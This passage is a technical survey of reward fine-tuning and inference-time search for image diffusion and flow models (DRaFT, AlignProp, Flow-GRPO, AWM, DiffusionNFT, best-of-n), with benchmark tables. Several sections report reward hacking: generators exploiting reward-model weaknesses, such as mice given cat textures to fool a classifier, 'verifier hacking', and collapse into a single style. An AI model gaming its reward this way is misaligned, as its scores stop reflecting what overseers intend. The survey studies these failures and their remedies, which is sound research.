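Clark and colleagues report that reward backpropagation raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO on the same 45 animal prompts. Black and colleagues' original DDPO curve came from a faulty implementation of the aesthetic reward, so Black reran the experiment. The corrected run reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. If the factor of 200 refers to queries, reward backpropagation reached that score in fewer than 250, or about 60 updates with four images each.

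A simple case shows why the gap can be so large. Suppose a picture consists of d numbers, each the sum of a mean chosen by the model and independent Gaussian noise, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The reward's gradient is the list of weights, so one picture gives it exactly. A policy gradient estimates those weights from how the reward varies with the noise. Even with an ideal baseline, the variance of an estimate from one picture is d + 1 times the squared length of the true gradient. If d is 10,000, the typical error after averaging over about 10,000 pictures is still as large as the gradient itself. Real rewards aren't linear, and each of the generator's parameters affects many pixels, so this example explains the direction of the gap better than its size.

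Prabhudesai and colleagues found a smaller advantage over DDPO, about 25-fold in both data and time. Besides the aesthetic score, they used HPSv2, a reward model trained on about 798,000 human choices between pictures. The table gives average rewards after 100 epochs with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Reward and prompts | Base model | RWR | DDPO | AlignProp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic, training animals | 5.73 | 6.21 | 7.18 | 8.94 |
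| Aesthetic, new animals | 5.64 | 6.04 | 6.82 | 8.71 |
| HPSv2, training prompts | 2.74 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 3.30 |
| HPSv2, new prompts | 2.86 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.32 |

On identical hardware, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. But the base model already scored 2.74, so both times are for an improvement of only 0.06. In a human study of models trained on HPSv2, raters preferred the quality of AlignProp's images to that of DDPO's in 82% of responses. They preferred AlignProp to the base model almost as often, in 79%, which is further evidence that DDPO had hardly changed the model. The study therefore doesn't show which method produces better images at the same reward.

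Gradients also don't remove the need for varied samples, since they can only improve pictures the model already generates. In *DiffExp*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion with DDPO on the single prompt "a dolphin riding a bike". The model never generated a bike, and only the style of its pictures changed. They then made the training pictures more varied by using weak guidance in the early denoising steps and randomly emphasizing words in the prompt. Both DDPO and AlignProp then needed about 20% fewer samples to reach the same reward.

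### Training or choosing the best of 16?

In a larger test, Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates of 16 images each. The table gives average HPSv2 scores on separate test prompts. They report these scores on a scale ten times smaller than AlignProp's.

| Model | HPSv2 |
| --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (base model) | 0.2695 |
| SDXL Base 0.9, a larger model without reward training | 0.2773 |
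| DRaFT-50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-1, trained on PickScore instead | 0.2875 |

The comparison also included best-of-16 from the unchanged base model. Clark and colleagues plot its score in a bar chart without printing the value, but it was below DRaFT-LV's 0.3536, the highest score of any method.

DRaFT's training run generated 160,000 pictures. Best-of-16 generates 15 more pictures per request than the fine-tuned model, so these extra pictures match the training run's total after about 10,700 requests. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, DRaFT-LV's extra passes raise the break-even point to about 12,400 requests, and full backpropagation with checkpointing would raise it to about 43,000. These figures leave out the compute needed to run the reward model. A popular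 image service would quickly pass any of these break-even points, but someone who needs a few hundred pictures would use less compute with best-of-16. Best-of-16 also stays within 1.84 nats of the base model, while DRaFT has no such limit.

Much of DRaFT's gain may be specific to the reward model used in training. Training on PickScore, another model of human preferences, raised the HPSv2 score by less than a quarter as much as training on HPSv2 itself. Some of that difference arises because the two reward models learned from different people and pictures. But a generator's score on the reward model it was trained on is weak evidence of how much people would like its images.

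The two groups disagree about how far to backpropagate. In AlignProp's tests, K = 1 scored 2.91 and K = 10 scored 3.14, compared with 3.30 for random truncation. Clark and colleagues got much better results with K = 1 than with K = 50. Their one-step model also scored far above AlignProp's, even allowing for the different scales, so AlignProp's one-step version was probably undertrained or poorly tuned. Both groups had trouble with full backpropagation, which in Prabhudesai and colleagues' runs led the model to produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs.

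### Collapse and partial remedies

Truncation delays this collapse but doesn't prevent it, and all of Clark and colleagues' gradient methods eventually collapsed on the aesthetic reward. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units didn't help. Rewarding differences between pictures in the same batch made them more varied but lowered the aesthetic score.

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) proved that without a penalty, the model that maximizes the reward always draws the same highest-scoring image, as Korbak and colleagues had observed for text. Their proof also explains why random switching failed, since the altered predictor, averaged over the random choices, is another fixed reward with its own best image.

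Clark and colleagues had the most success with scaling down the adapter after training:

weights = base weights + a · adapter, with a between 0 and 1

They used a = 0.75 for a model trained on several rewards. To compare remedies, they trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore, and scaling gave a better trade-off between the two scores than early stopping or a KL penalty. Scaling also lets a developer try many values of a without retraining. Jena and colleagues show that, near a local optimum, scaling by a is equivalent to training with a quadratic penalty of strength (1 − a)/a on the distance from the base weights, so a scale of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty strength of one third.

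Scaling weakens the adapter equally at every denoising step, although the steps do different work. Early steps mostly settle the layout and later ones add detail. Jena and colleagues therefore propose annealed importance guidance (AIG), which blends the two models' predictions during generation:

prediction = γₜ · base prediction + (1 − γₜ) · fine-tuned prediction

The weight γₜ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, so the base model determines the composition and the fine-tuned model finishes the picture. In tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, AIG kept more diversity at a given reward than either adapter scaling or a KL penalty. The KL penalty also took a lot of compute to tune. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours, and a weight of 10 worked well for SDXL but broke Stable Diffusion 1.4.

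Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, tested a simpler version that switches from the base model to the fine-tuned one partway through generating a picture. Their training method, also called ImageReFL, starts from partly noised photographs, so the model learns to improve a picture in the last few steps. The table gives results for SDXL after training on HPSv2.1. Diversity is the average difference between pictures for the same prompt.

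| Method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReFL | 39.31 | 1.475 | 0.153 |
| ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 1.295 | 0.233 |
| ReFL, second half of the steps only | 37.02 | 1.445 | 0.232 |
| ImageReFL, last 5 of 40 steps only | 37.00 | 1.519 | 0.212 |

Ordinary ReFL has the highest score on the reward it trained on and by far the lowest diversity. Switching models halfway lowers the ImageReward score, which the training didn't use, only slightly and restores as much diversity as AIG does. With SDXL and this training reward, raters found ImageReFL's pictures more diverse than ReFL's in 68.5% of comparisons and more attractive in 72.3%. With the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, they slightly preferred the look of ReFL's pictures. All the blending and switching methods need two sets of weights during generation.

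Collapse can also occur without backpropagating through the reward. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared PPO, which doesn't use the reward's gradient, with a variant that generates several pictures per prompt and uses the average reward of the other pictures as each picture's baseline. With four pictures per prompt, the variant reached a higher aesthetic reward than PPO on all four test prompts and kept more diversity. The choice of baseline can therefore affect collapse.

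However, reward backpropagation lets the generator directly exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this by training a generator to draw mice that a classifier would label as cats. The mice kept their shape but acquired cat-like textures. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats ordinary reward hacking as the same kind of adversarial attack. It counters this by taking gradients from a smoothed reward, whose score is less sensitive to small changes.

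A KL penalty may only delay reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards, much as Gao and colleagues had found for text. Training on several rewards at once made hacking milder and delayed it, but developers still had to stop training early.

### Aiming for the tilted distribution

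The usual KL penalty also has the wrong optimum for most image samplers. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adjoint Matching* that the penalty compares the two models' paths from the same starting noise. Training can therefore shift probability between pictures that share a starting noise, but can't make a good starting noise more common. Suppose a noiseless sampler produces the three outputs from earlier, and each starting noise always leads to the same one. The penalized optimum leaves the probabilities of A, B and C at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the tilted distribution with β = 1 is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

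They solve this by adding enough noise early in sampling that the finished picture no longer depends on the starting noise. They prove that the penalized optimum is then exactly the tilted distribution. Developers need this noise only during fine-tuning and can use a noiseless sampler afterwards.

Adjoint matching also replaces direct backpropagation into the weights with a regression. It takes the reward's slope at the finished picture and carries it backwards through the base model's denoising steps. This gives a target correction for each step, and the fine-tuned model learns to match it:

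minimize Σₜ ‖uₜ + σₜaₜ‖²

Here uₜ is the scaled difference between the fine-tuned and base predictions, σₜ is the noise level, and aₜ is the gradient of the negative reward, propagated back to step t. As *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains, aₜ generally differs from the true gradient because it omits terms that depend on the fine-tuned model. Omitting them saves computation without changing the optimum.

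Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a flow model on ImageReward and gave each method roughly the same training time. The table shows results with noiseless sampling. The factor λ multiplies the reward, so a larger λ weakens the pull towards the base model.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.7 |
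| DRaFT-1 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 (full backpropagation) | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 1,000 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 12,500 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.2 |

DRaFT-1 lost about half of the base model's diversity. Adjoint matching with λ = 12,500 lost about a third and scored at least as well on two preference models that were not used in its training. Adjoint matching's advantage over DRaFT-40 was much smaller.

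The theory probably doesn't explain all of the remaining diversity. With λ = 12,500, a difference of 0.001 in ImageReward would multiply the relative odds of two pictures by about 270,000 in the tilted distribution. A model that reached this target would have very little variety left, so the trained model must have stopped well short of it. The target is less extreme with the smaller λ of 1,000, but a difference of 0.01 would still multiply the odds by about 22,000.

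### Why text has no direct equivalent

Sampling a token is a discrete step, so the reward's gradient can't pass through it. If a small update raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.31, the sampler usually draws the same token and occasionally a different one. Many text rewards, such as a verifier that returns right or wrong, aren't differentiable either. Some image rewards have the same problem. To train on JPEG compression, Clark and colleagues had to write a differentiable version of the algorithm.

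*Judge the Judges* (2019) describes two ways around discrete tokens. One is the policy gradient, and the other is the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces each sampled token with a weighted mixture of tokens:

weight of token i = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The gᵢ are random numbers, and the temperature τ controls how close the mixture is to a single token. In the three-output example, with random numbers of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4, ordinary sampling would choose B. At τ = 1, the mixture is 33% A, 60% B and 7% C. Gradients can pass through it, but it isn't readable text. At τ = 0.1, it is 99.8% B, and its slope is almost zero. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) warns that a network trained on mixtures can behave very differently when it receives real tokens.

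*SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses the Gumbel-softmax to let language models reason in mixtures of token embeddings. Its form of GRPO uses this relaxation to assign credit to token probabilities. It still uses the reward as a score for each answer, so it is a policy-gradient method over these mixtures rather than a text version of DRaFT.

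## Policy gradients and weighted regression on flow-based image models

The policy-gradient methods of 2023 relied on the noise that a diffusion sampler adds at each step. Newer image generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 from Stability AI and FLUX from Black Forest Labs, are flow models, and their usual samplers add no noise. In 2025, researchers added noise to the sampler so that policy gradients would work. Others then found that weighted regression, which had performed worse than policy gradients on the older models, could train flow models much faster.

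### Adding noise to a deterministic sampler

A flow model learns from mixtures of a clean picture x₀ and pure noise z, in proportions set by a time t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·z

The network takes xₜ as input and learns to predict the velocity z − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity backwards to t = 0. Only the starting noise is random, and each later step is deterministic, so a policy gradient has no useful step probabilities to raise or lower, and the steps add no exploration.

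Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding random noise at every step and removing slightly more of the predicted noise to compensate. For a backward step of size h and noise level σ, with v as the predicted velocity, the next picture is

xₜ − h·[v + (σ²/2t)·(xₜ + (1 − t)·v)] + σ√h · ε

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The expression xₜ + (1 − t)·v is the network's estimate of z. With small enough steps, the distribution of pictures at every noise level is the same as under the original sampler.

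Suppose a pixel has the value 0.60 at t = 0.5, and the network predicts a velocity of 0.80. With h = 0.1, the original sampler always moves the pixel to 0.52. With σ = 0.7, the new sampler draws from a Gaussian with a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.22. This makes the probability of each step easy to compute, as in DDPO, and GRPO's group-based advantage determines whether training raises or lowers that probability.

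With too little noise, the model explored slowly, and with far too much, the pictures degraded until every reward was zero. Liu and colleagues also cut the number of sampling steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The ten-step pictures had blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO depends only on which pictures for a prompt are better than the others.

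### Results with and without a penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters, separately on each of three rewards, generating 24 images per prompt. The first reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the number, colours and positions of objects. The second measured how closely the text in an image matched the requested text, and the third was PickScore.

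GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of the gain came from tasks the model had done poorly on, such as placing one object to the left of another, where accuracy rose from 24% to 99%. Some of the skill carried over to larger counts. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

The table shows what happened to other quality measures on a separate set of prompts. DeQA rates technical quality, including problems such as distortion and damaged textures.

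| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | | | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
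| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the first two rewards, the penalty preserved image quality with almost no loss in task score, though training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. Gao and colleagues had found that the two were equivalent for text, and the type of reward may explain the difference. GenEval doesn't measure how attractive a picture is, so two models with the same score can produce very different-looking pictures, and the penalty favors the model that more closely resembles the base model. Such differences between models with the same score are less likely when the reward model is trained on overall preference.

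PickScore does respond to appearance, and removing the penalty when training on PickScore did little harm to the quality scores. But the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. PickScore rates one picture at a time, so it can't detect this loss of variety.

### Why DDPO's training target is noisy

Flow-GRPO takes its step probabilities from DDPO. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM) shows that DDPO is a form of denoising regression, but with a noisier target than in pretraining.

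The pretraining target depends on the clean image x₀. Many clean images could have produced the same xₜ, so the target varies, and the network learns the average target for that xₜ.

DDPO raises the log-probability of a sampled step. The step is Gaussian, so this means reducing the squared distance between the network's predicted mean and the image xₛ that the sampler drew, where s is slightly smaller than t. This is also a regression, but its target is computed from xₛ, which still contains most of the noise.

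The two regressions seem to use different data, since DDPO's pairs of xₛ and xₜ come from removing noise and pretraining adds it. But a 1986 theorem by Haussmann and Pardoux on running diffusions backwards implies that such pairs have the same joint distribution in both directions, apart from the error caused by finite steps. This makes the targets directly comparable. For a given xₜ they have the same average, so both regressions have the same optimum. However, the target based on xₛ also contains independent Gaussian noise, whose variance in each pixel is

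κ(s, t) = (1 − t)²s² / (t² · [t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)²])

The added variance is zero when s = 0 and grows without limit as s approaches t. At t = 0.5, a step to s = 0.4 adds a variance of 3.2, and a shorter step to s = 0.475 adds 18. The variance of the clean target on the same scale is at most 4 on average. Shorter steps make each target noisier, but they give more targets per picture to average over.

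Adding the reward doesn't change the argument. Once the finished picture is known, its advantage A is a fixed number that multiplies either regression. For fresh samples, DDPO's expected gradient at each noise level is then proportional to the gradient of the ordinary pretraining loss weighted by A. AWM trains on that loss directly:

minimize E[A · ‖v(xₜ, t) − (z − x₀)‖²]

Training pushes the network's prediction away from the training targets for images with a negative advantage. The method uses the same kind of likelihood approximation that Black and colleagues blamed for RWR's poor results.

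The AWM paper tested the variance argument by training small image models from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64 with each type of target. Models trained on the noisy target produced worse images after the same amount of training. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the test involved no reward, so it can't show how much of AWM's speed advantage comes from the cleaner target.

### How much faster is it?

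The table shows how many times faster AWM reached roughly Flow-GRPO's score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, measured in GPU-hours.

| Reward | Early settings | Final settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenEval | 8.0 | 16.5 |
| Text rendering | 23.6 | 19.1 |
| PickScore | 10.5 | 34.7 |

AWM's largest speedup was for PickScore, where it took 27.6 GPU-hours instead of 956. On FLUX, AWM was 8.5 times as fast for text rendering and 6.8 times as fast for PickScore.

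The new loss doesn't account for the whole speed-up. The early settings used a simple noisy sampler and classifier-free guidance. The final ones used a more advanced sampler with fewer steps, no guidance, and a KL penalty measured from a moving average of the model in training. These changes more than tripled the PickScore speed-up, although both versions trained on the clean target. (The final text-rendering figure is for a higher accuracy, 92% instead of 89%, so it understates the improvement.)

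AWM makes some of these changes possible. DDPO learns from the exact steps that produced each picture, so it needs a noisy sampler. AWM needs only the finished picture and its reward, so developers can use any sampler. In AWM's tests, noisy and noiseless samplers gave similar rewards.

### Using low-reward pictures

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trains on finished pictures with the ordinary denoising target, but it handles low-reward pictures differently. It first converts each reward into a number r between 0 and 1. A picture with an average reward for its prompt gets 0.5, and clearly better or worse ones get close to 1 or 0.

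Write v_old for the prediction of the model that drew the pictures and d for the change in the new model's prediction. The loss is

r · ‖v_old + β·d − target‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v_old − β·d − target‖²

The first term fits the new prediction to good pictures, and the second fits the prediction's reflection across v_old to bad ones. Suppose β = 1 and v_old is 0.5 for some pixel, where a good picture has a target of 0.7 and a bad one has a target of 0.3. Fitting the good picture moves the prediction to 0.7. Fitting the bad picture moves the reflection to 0.3, which also moves the prediction to 0.7. With β = 0.1, either picture would move the prediction to 2.5, so a smaller β makes the update stronger.

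AWM's loss alone has no such stopping point. With advantages of +1 and −1 for the same two pictures, the squared terms cancel, leaving a straight line that keeps pushing the prediction upwards. A penalty for moving away from v_old supplies the stopping point. In fact, the two methods are almost the same near v_old. If A = 2r − 1, expanding the squares and dividing by β turns DiffusionNFT's loss into

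2A·d·(v_old − target) + β·d² + a constant

AWM's loss with a penalty of β·d² is the same as DiffusionNFT's except for an additional A·d² term, which is negligible while d is small. DiffusionNFT's β therefore penalizes moving away from the model that generated the samples, not the base model.

Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO on four single-reward tasks. On GenEval, DiffusionNFT reached 98% within about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%. DiffusionNFT also started at 24% instead of 63% because it didn't use guidance. Some of its early gain therefore made up for the lack of guidance, but the finished model generates images without the extra network pass that guidance needs.

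When Zheng and colleagues always sampled images from the latest model, rewards rose quickly but training became unstable. They got better results by sampling from a moving average of recent models and making that average change more slowly as training went on.

### What separates these methods from RWR

Unlike the one-round RWR of 2023, the regression methods that work on flow models keep drawing new samples, compare each image with others for the same prompt, and push the model away from poor images.

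Training on new samples doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with three simpler updates, all using groups of 24 images. The first fine-tuned on the best image in each group. The other two came from earlier work on video generation. Flow-RWR weighted every image by a softmax of the rewards, and Flow-DPO trained on the best and worst images as a pair. In the online versions, the model that generated the images was replaced every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO beat all of these methods on PickScore and object composition, with online DPO second. Fine-tuning on the best image and DPO both improved over time, but RWR did not.

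RWR's weights may have favored good images too weakly. GenEval rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with a softmax temperature of 1, a perfect image would get only 2.7 times the weight of a complete failure. Choosing the best of 24 images selects much more strongly.

Subtracting a baseline also has little effect by itself when the weights are exponential, because it multiplies every weight for a prompt by the same factor. It matters much more in AWM, where it makes the weights of below-average images negative.

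There is some direct evidence that negative weights help. When Zheng and colleagues removed the term for low-reward pictures, rewards collapsed almost at once. They contrast this with language models, where training only on good answers remains a strong baseline. But the remaining term still gave an average picture a weight of 0.5, so it was closer to RWR than to a strict filter. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training only on the best picture in each group did improve the model, so diffusion and flow models can learn from good pictures alone, at least when the selection is strict.

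*Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) derives both families from one objective, the reward of the finished picture minus a penalty of strength τ for changing the base model's denoising steps. Differentiating this objective gives a policy gradient, which reduces to DDPO when τ = 0. Solving for the optimum under a KL penalty gives the tilted distribution, which leads to RWR with weights of exp(r/τ). Other penalties give different weights, but these are never negative either. Under some penalties, the weight is exactly zero for pictures whose reward is far enough below a baseline, so the weighting acts partly as a filter.

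The two methods performed differently even though they share an objective. Yang and colleagues used each method to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older diffusion model, on HPSv2, and compared the resulting images with the base model's. The table shows how often HPSv2 scored the trained model's images higher.

| Trained part | Weighted loss | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA adapter | 61% | 90% |
| Small separate network, base model frozen | 68% | 70% |
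| LoRA adapter and separate network, trained separately | 71% | 93% |

PPO clearly beat the weighted loss whenever there was a LoRA adapter, even though training with the weighted loss used a baseline and new images every two updates. This fits the idea that negative weights matter, but PPO also used step probabilities and a different number of updates. The chosen settings also made the weights extreme. An image scoring 0.001 above the baseline got 7.4 times the weight of one at the baseline, and an image had to score a full point below the baseline to get a weight of zero. In practice, this was almost the same as exponential weighting with a very small τ. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative weights, and a milder setting might have done better or worse.

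### Reward hacking and lost diversity

The faster methods appear to move further from the original pictures. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compared three of them at almost the same GenEval score. Higher DreamSim values mean more varied pictures.

| Method | GenEval | FID | Diversity (DreamSim) | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
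| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 114 | 0.224 | 1.22 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.96 | 144 | 0.151 | 1.23 |
| AWM | 0.95 | 159 | 0.124 | 1.03 |
| DiffusionNFT, several rewards | 0.94 | 145 | 0.143 | 1.48 |

Flow-GRPO, the slowest to train, had the lowest FID and the most varied images. The three single-reward models rank the same way on the second value the paper gives for each measure. Training on several rewards gave DiffusionNFT a much higher ImageReward score but no more diversity.

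The cause may be how each method limits drift, rather than the regression loss. Flow-GRPO's standard penalty measures drift from the base model, whereas AWM's final settings measure it from a moving average, and DiffusionNFT's β limits only the distance from a recent model. The last two therefore allow small changes to add up. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) offers some support for this. A model trained with DiffusionNFT had learned to produce plain white backgrounds, and adding an adaptive KL penalty made them less common while rewards stayed high.

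*ReNFT* (2026) also found less diversity with DiffusionNFT than with Flow-GRPO. After training on GenEval, DiffusionNFT was 9% to 15% lower on the three diversity measures. But it also reached a GenEval score of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for Flow-GRPO, so part of the difference in diversity may come from stronger optimization.

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that long training with Flow-GRPO produced intermittent grid-like patterns in the images. The images' style also drifted, which the paper attributes to noisy updates that change the model at random until it reaches a given reward. PPO on text can similarly increase KL divergence through changes unrelated to the reward.

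The penalty also appears to protect diversity less in later measurements than in Liu and colleagues' example pictures. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different pictures in a set.

| Model | Training | Reward | Vendi score | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.27 | 79.0 | 1.00 |
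| | GRPO | 0.59 | 36.9 | 0.20 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 43.7 | 0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 0.17 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 0.74 | 36.2 | 0.07 |

Recall measures how much of the base model's range of pictures the trained model still covers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the penalty recovered only about a sixth of the lost Vendi score and slightly lowered the reward. In a second test with that model, the penalized version had a higher reward and a slightly higher Vendi score, so weaker optimization alone doesn't explain the small gain in diversity. A stronger penalty might keep more diversity, but Liu and colleagues' success with one setting doesn't guarantee success with another model or reward.

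A better-targeted reward may not solve the problem either. *FlowAWR* (2026), another advantage-weighted regression method, matched or exceeded DiffusionNFT's reward on GenEval and PickScore with fewer updates. It also showed less reward hacking on measures outside its training reward. But training only on object composition or text rendering typically made its pictures less attractive, because neither reward scores the picture as a whole. The researchers therefore then trained on several rewards in sequence.

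## Best-of-n and search when generating images

A developer can also search for a starting noise that leads to a good picture, without changing the image model's weights. If the sampler adds no further noise, only the starting noise varies, so choosing the best of n pictures is the same as choosing the best of n starting noises. Drawing the noises at random is the simplest way to search, but there are others.

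### Three ways to search

Image models can use extra compute to take more denoising steps, but the benefit levels off after a few dozen. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the extra compute for search and compares three search methods.

- Random search draws independent noises, finishes every picture and keeps the one with the highest score. This is ordinary best-of-n.
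- Zero-order search starts from one noise, tries a few others at a fixed distance from it, moves to the best of them and repeats.
- Search over paths stops several pictures partway and makes copies of each with different fresh noise. It then removes slightly more noise than it added, keeps the most promising copies, and repeats until the pictures are finished.

The main test used FLUX on the 200 DrawBench prompts. One picture takes 30 runs of the network, and each search had a budget of 2,880 runs, enough for 96 complete pictures. The table shows results for random search with different scorers. The ensemble averages each candidate's ranks from all three scorers. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in the search, graded the chosen pictures out of 100.

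| Scorer used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (one picture) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Searching for either a high aesthetic score or a high CLIP score lowered the other by 2% to 3%, which Ma and colleagues call "verifier hacking". This effect was far milder than the collapse that Clark and colleagues saw when they trained on the aesthetic score, and the scores Gemini gave the images still rose. Ma and colleagues point out that search can only pick images that the unchanged model already generates.

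Search can still reduce variety across a set of pictures. On ImageNet, where the model draws a given class of object, random search with a classifier as the scorer made the pictures more recognizable but more alike. The two local searches reduced this problem because they stay near their starting points. On DrawBench, however, random search beat both local searches with every scorer, both on that scorer's scores and on Gemini's ratings.

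Search also let PixArt-Σ match or beat a single picture from FLUX, a much larger model, on all four measures with about 9% of the compute. Three of those measures were part of the ensemble that chose the pictures, so only Gemini's score (85.6 for PixArt-Σ against 84.3 for FLUX) is independent evidence. On ImageNet, search could not make up the difference when the small model was much worse to begin with.

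### What one picture costs

The table shows the time needed to generate and score n pictures for each one served. It uses timings from a 2026 experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in which generating a picture took 1.75 seconds on one A100 GPU and scoring it took another 0.04 seconds. The KL limits come from the usual best-of-n formula.

| n | KL limit (nats) | GPU-seconds per picture served | GPU-hours for 10,000 pictures |
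| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, without scoring | 0 | 1.75 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 29 | 80 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 460 | 1,300 |

If rewards are Gaussian, the expected gain rises from about 1.8 standard deviations at n = 16 to 2.8 at n = 256. The last standard deviation therefore takes 240 more samples, 15 times as many as the first 1.8 took. The KL limits apply only to random search, because the local searches don't draw their candidates independently.

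Scoring takes a larger share of the compute when the generator produces an image in one step instead of many. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer that uses the generator's internal activations, so the image doesn't have to be decoded before scoring. This cut the combined time for generating and scoring by 63%.

### Pruning half-finished pictures

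Best-of-n finishes every picture, including those that are going badly. Image models allow earlier selection because every denoising step also provides a preview. A flow model's predicted velocity v gives

predicted picture = xₜ − t·v

In the earlier example, a pixel with the value 0.60 at t = 0.5 and a velocity of 0.80 has a predicted final value of 0.20. Doing this for every pixel gives a preview of the final image, which an ordinary reward model can score. A language model that writes one token at a time has no such preview, because the rest of a half-finished response hasn't been written yet.

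Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, used these previews in Feynman–Kac steering:

1. Start k pictures, called particles, from different noises.
2. Denoise them all for 20 of the 100 steps, then score their previews.
3. Draw k particles from the current k, with replacement, and with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · the particle's highest score so far). Promising pictures get copied and poor ones disappear.
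4. Continue denoising. The sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so the copies drift apart. Repeat the selection every 20 steps.
5. In the final selection, correct for the earlier ones, so that each picture's total weight is exp(λ · its final score).

Suppose four previews have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. With λ = 10, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the probabilities are about 1%, 26%, 72% and 0.5%. The next round will typically contain three copies of the third picture and one of the second.

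With enough particles, the finished images follow the tilted distribution. In their main test, Singhal and colleagues used only four particles and reported the image with the highest reward, so the method worked as an improved best-of-4. They used ImageReward as the reward, and the table shows GenEval scores.

| Model | One picture | One picture after fine-tuning | Best-of-4 | Steering, k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
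| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.437 (DDPO) | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 (DPO) | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.581 (DPO) | 0.635 | 0.649 |

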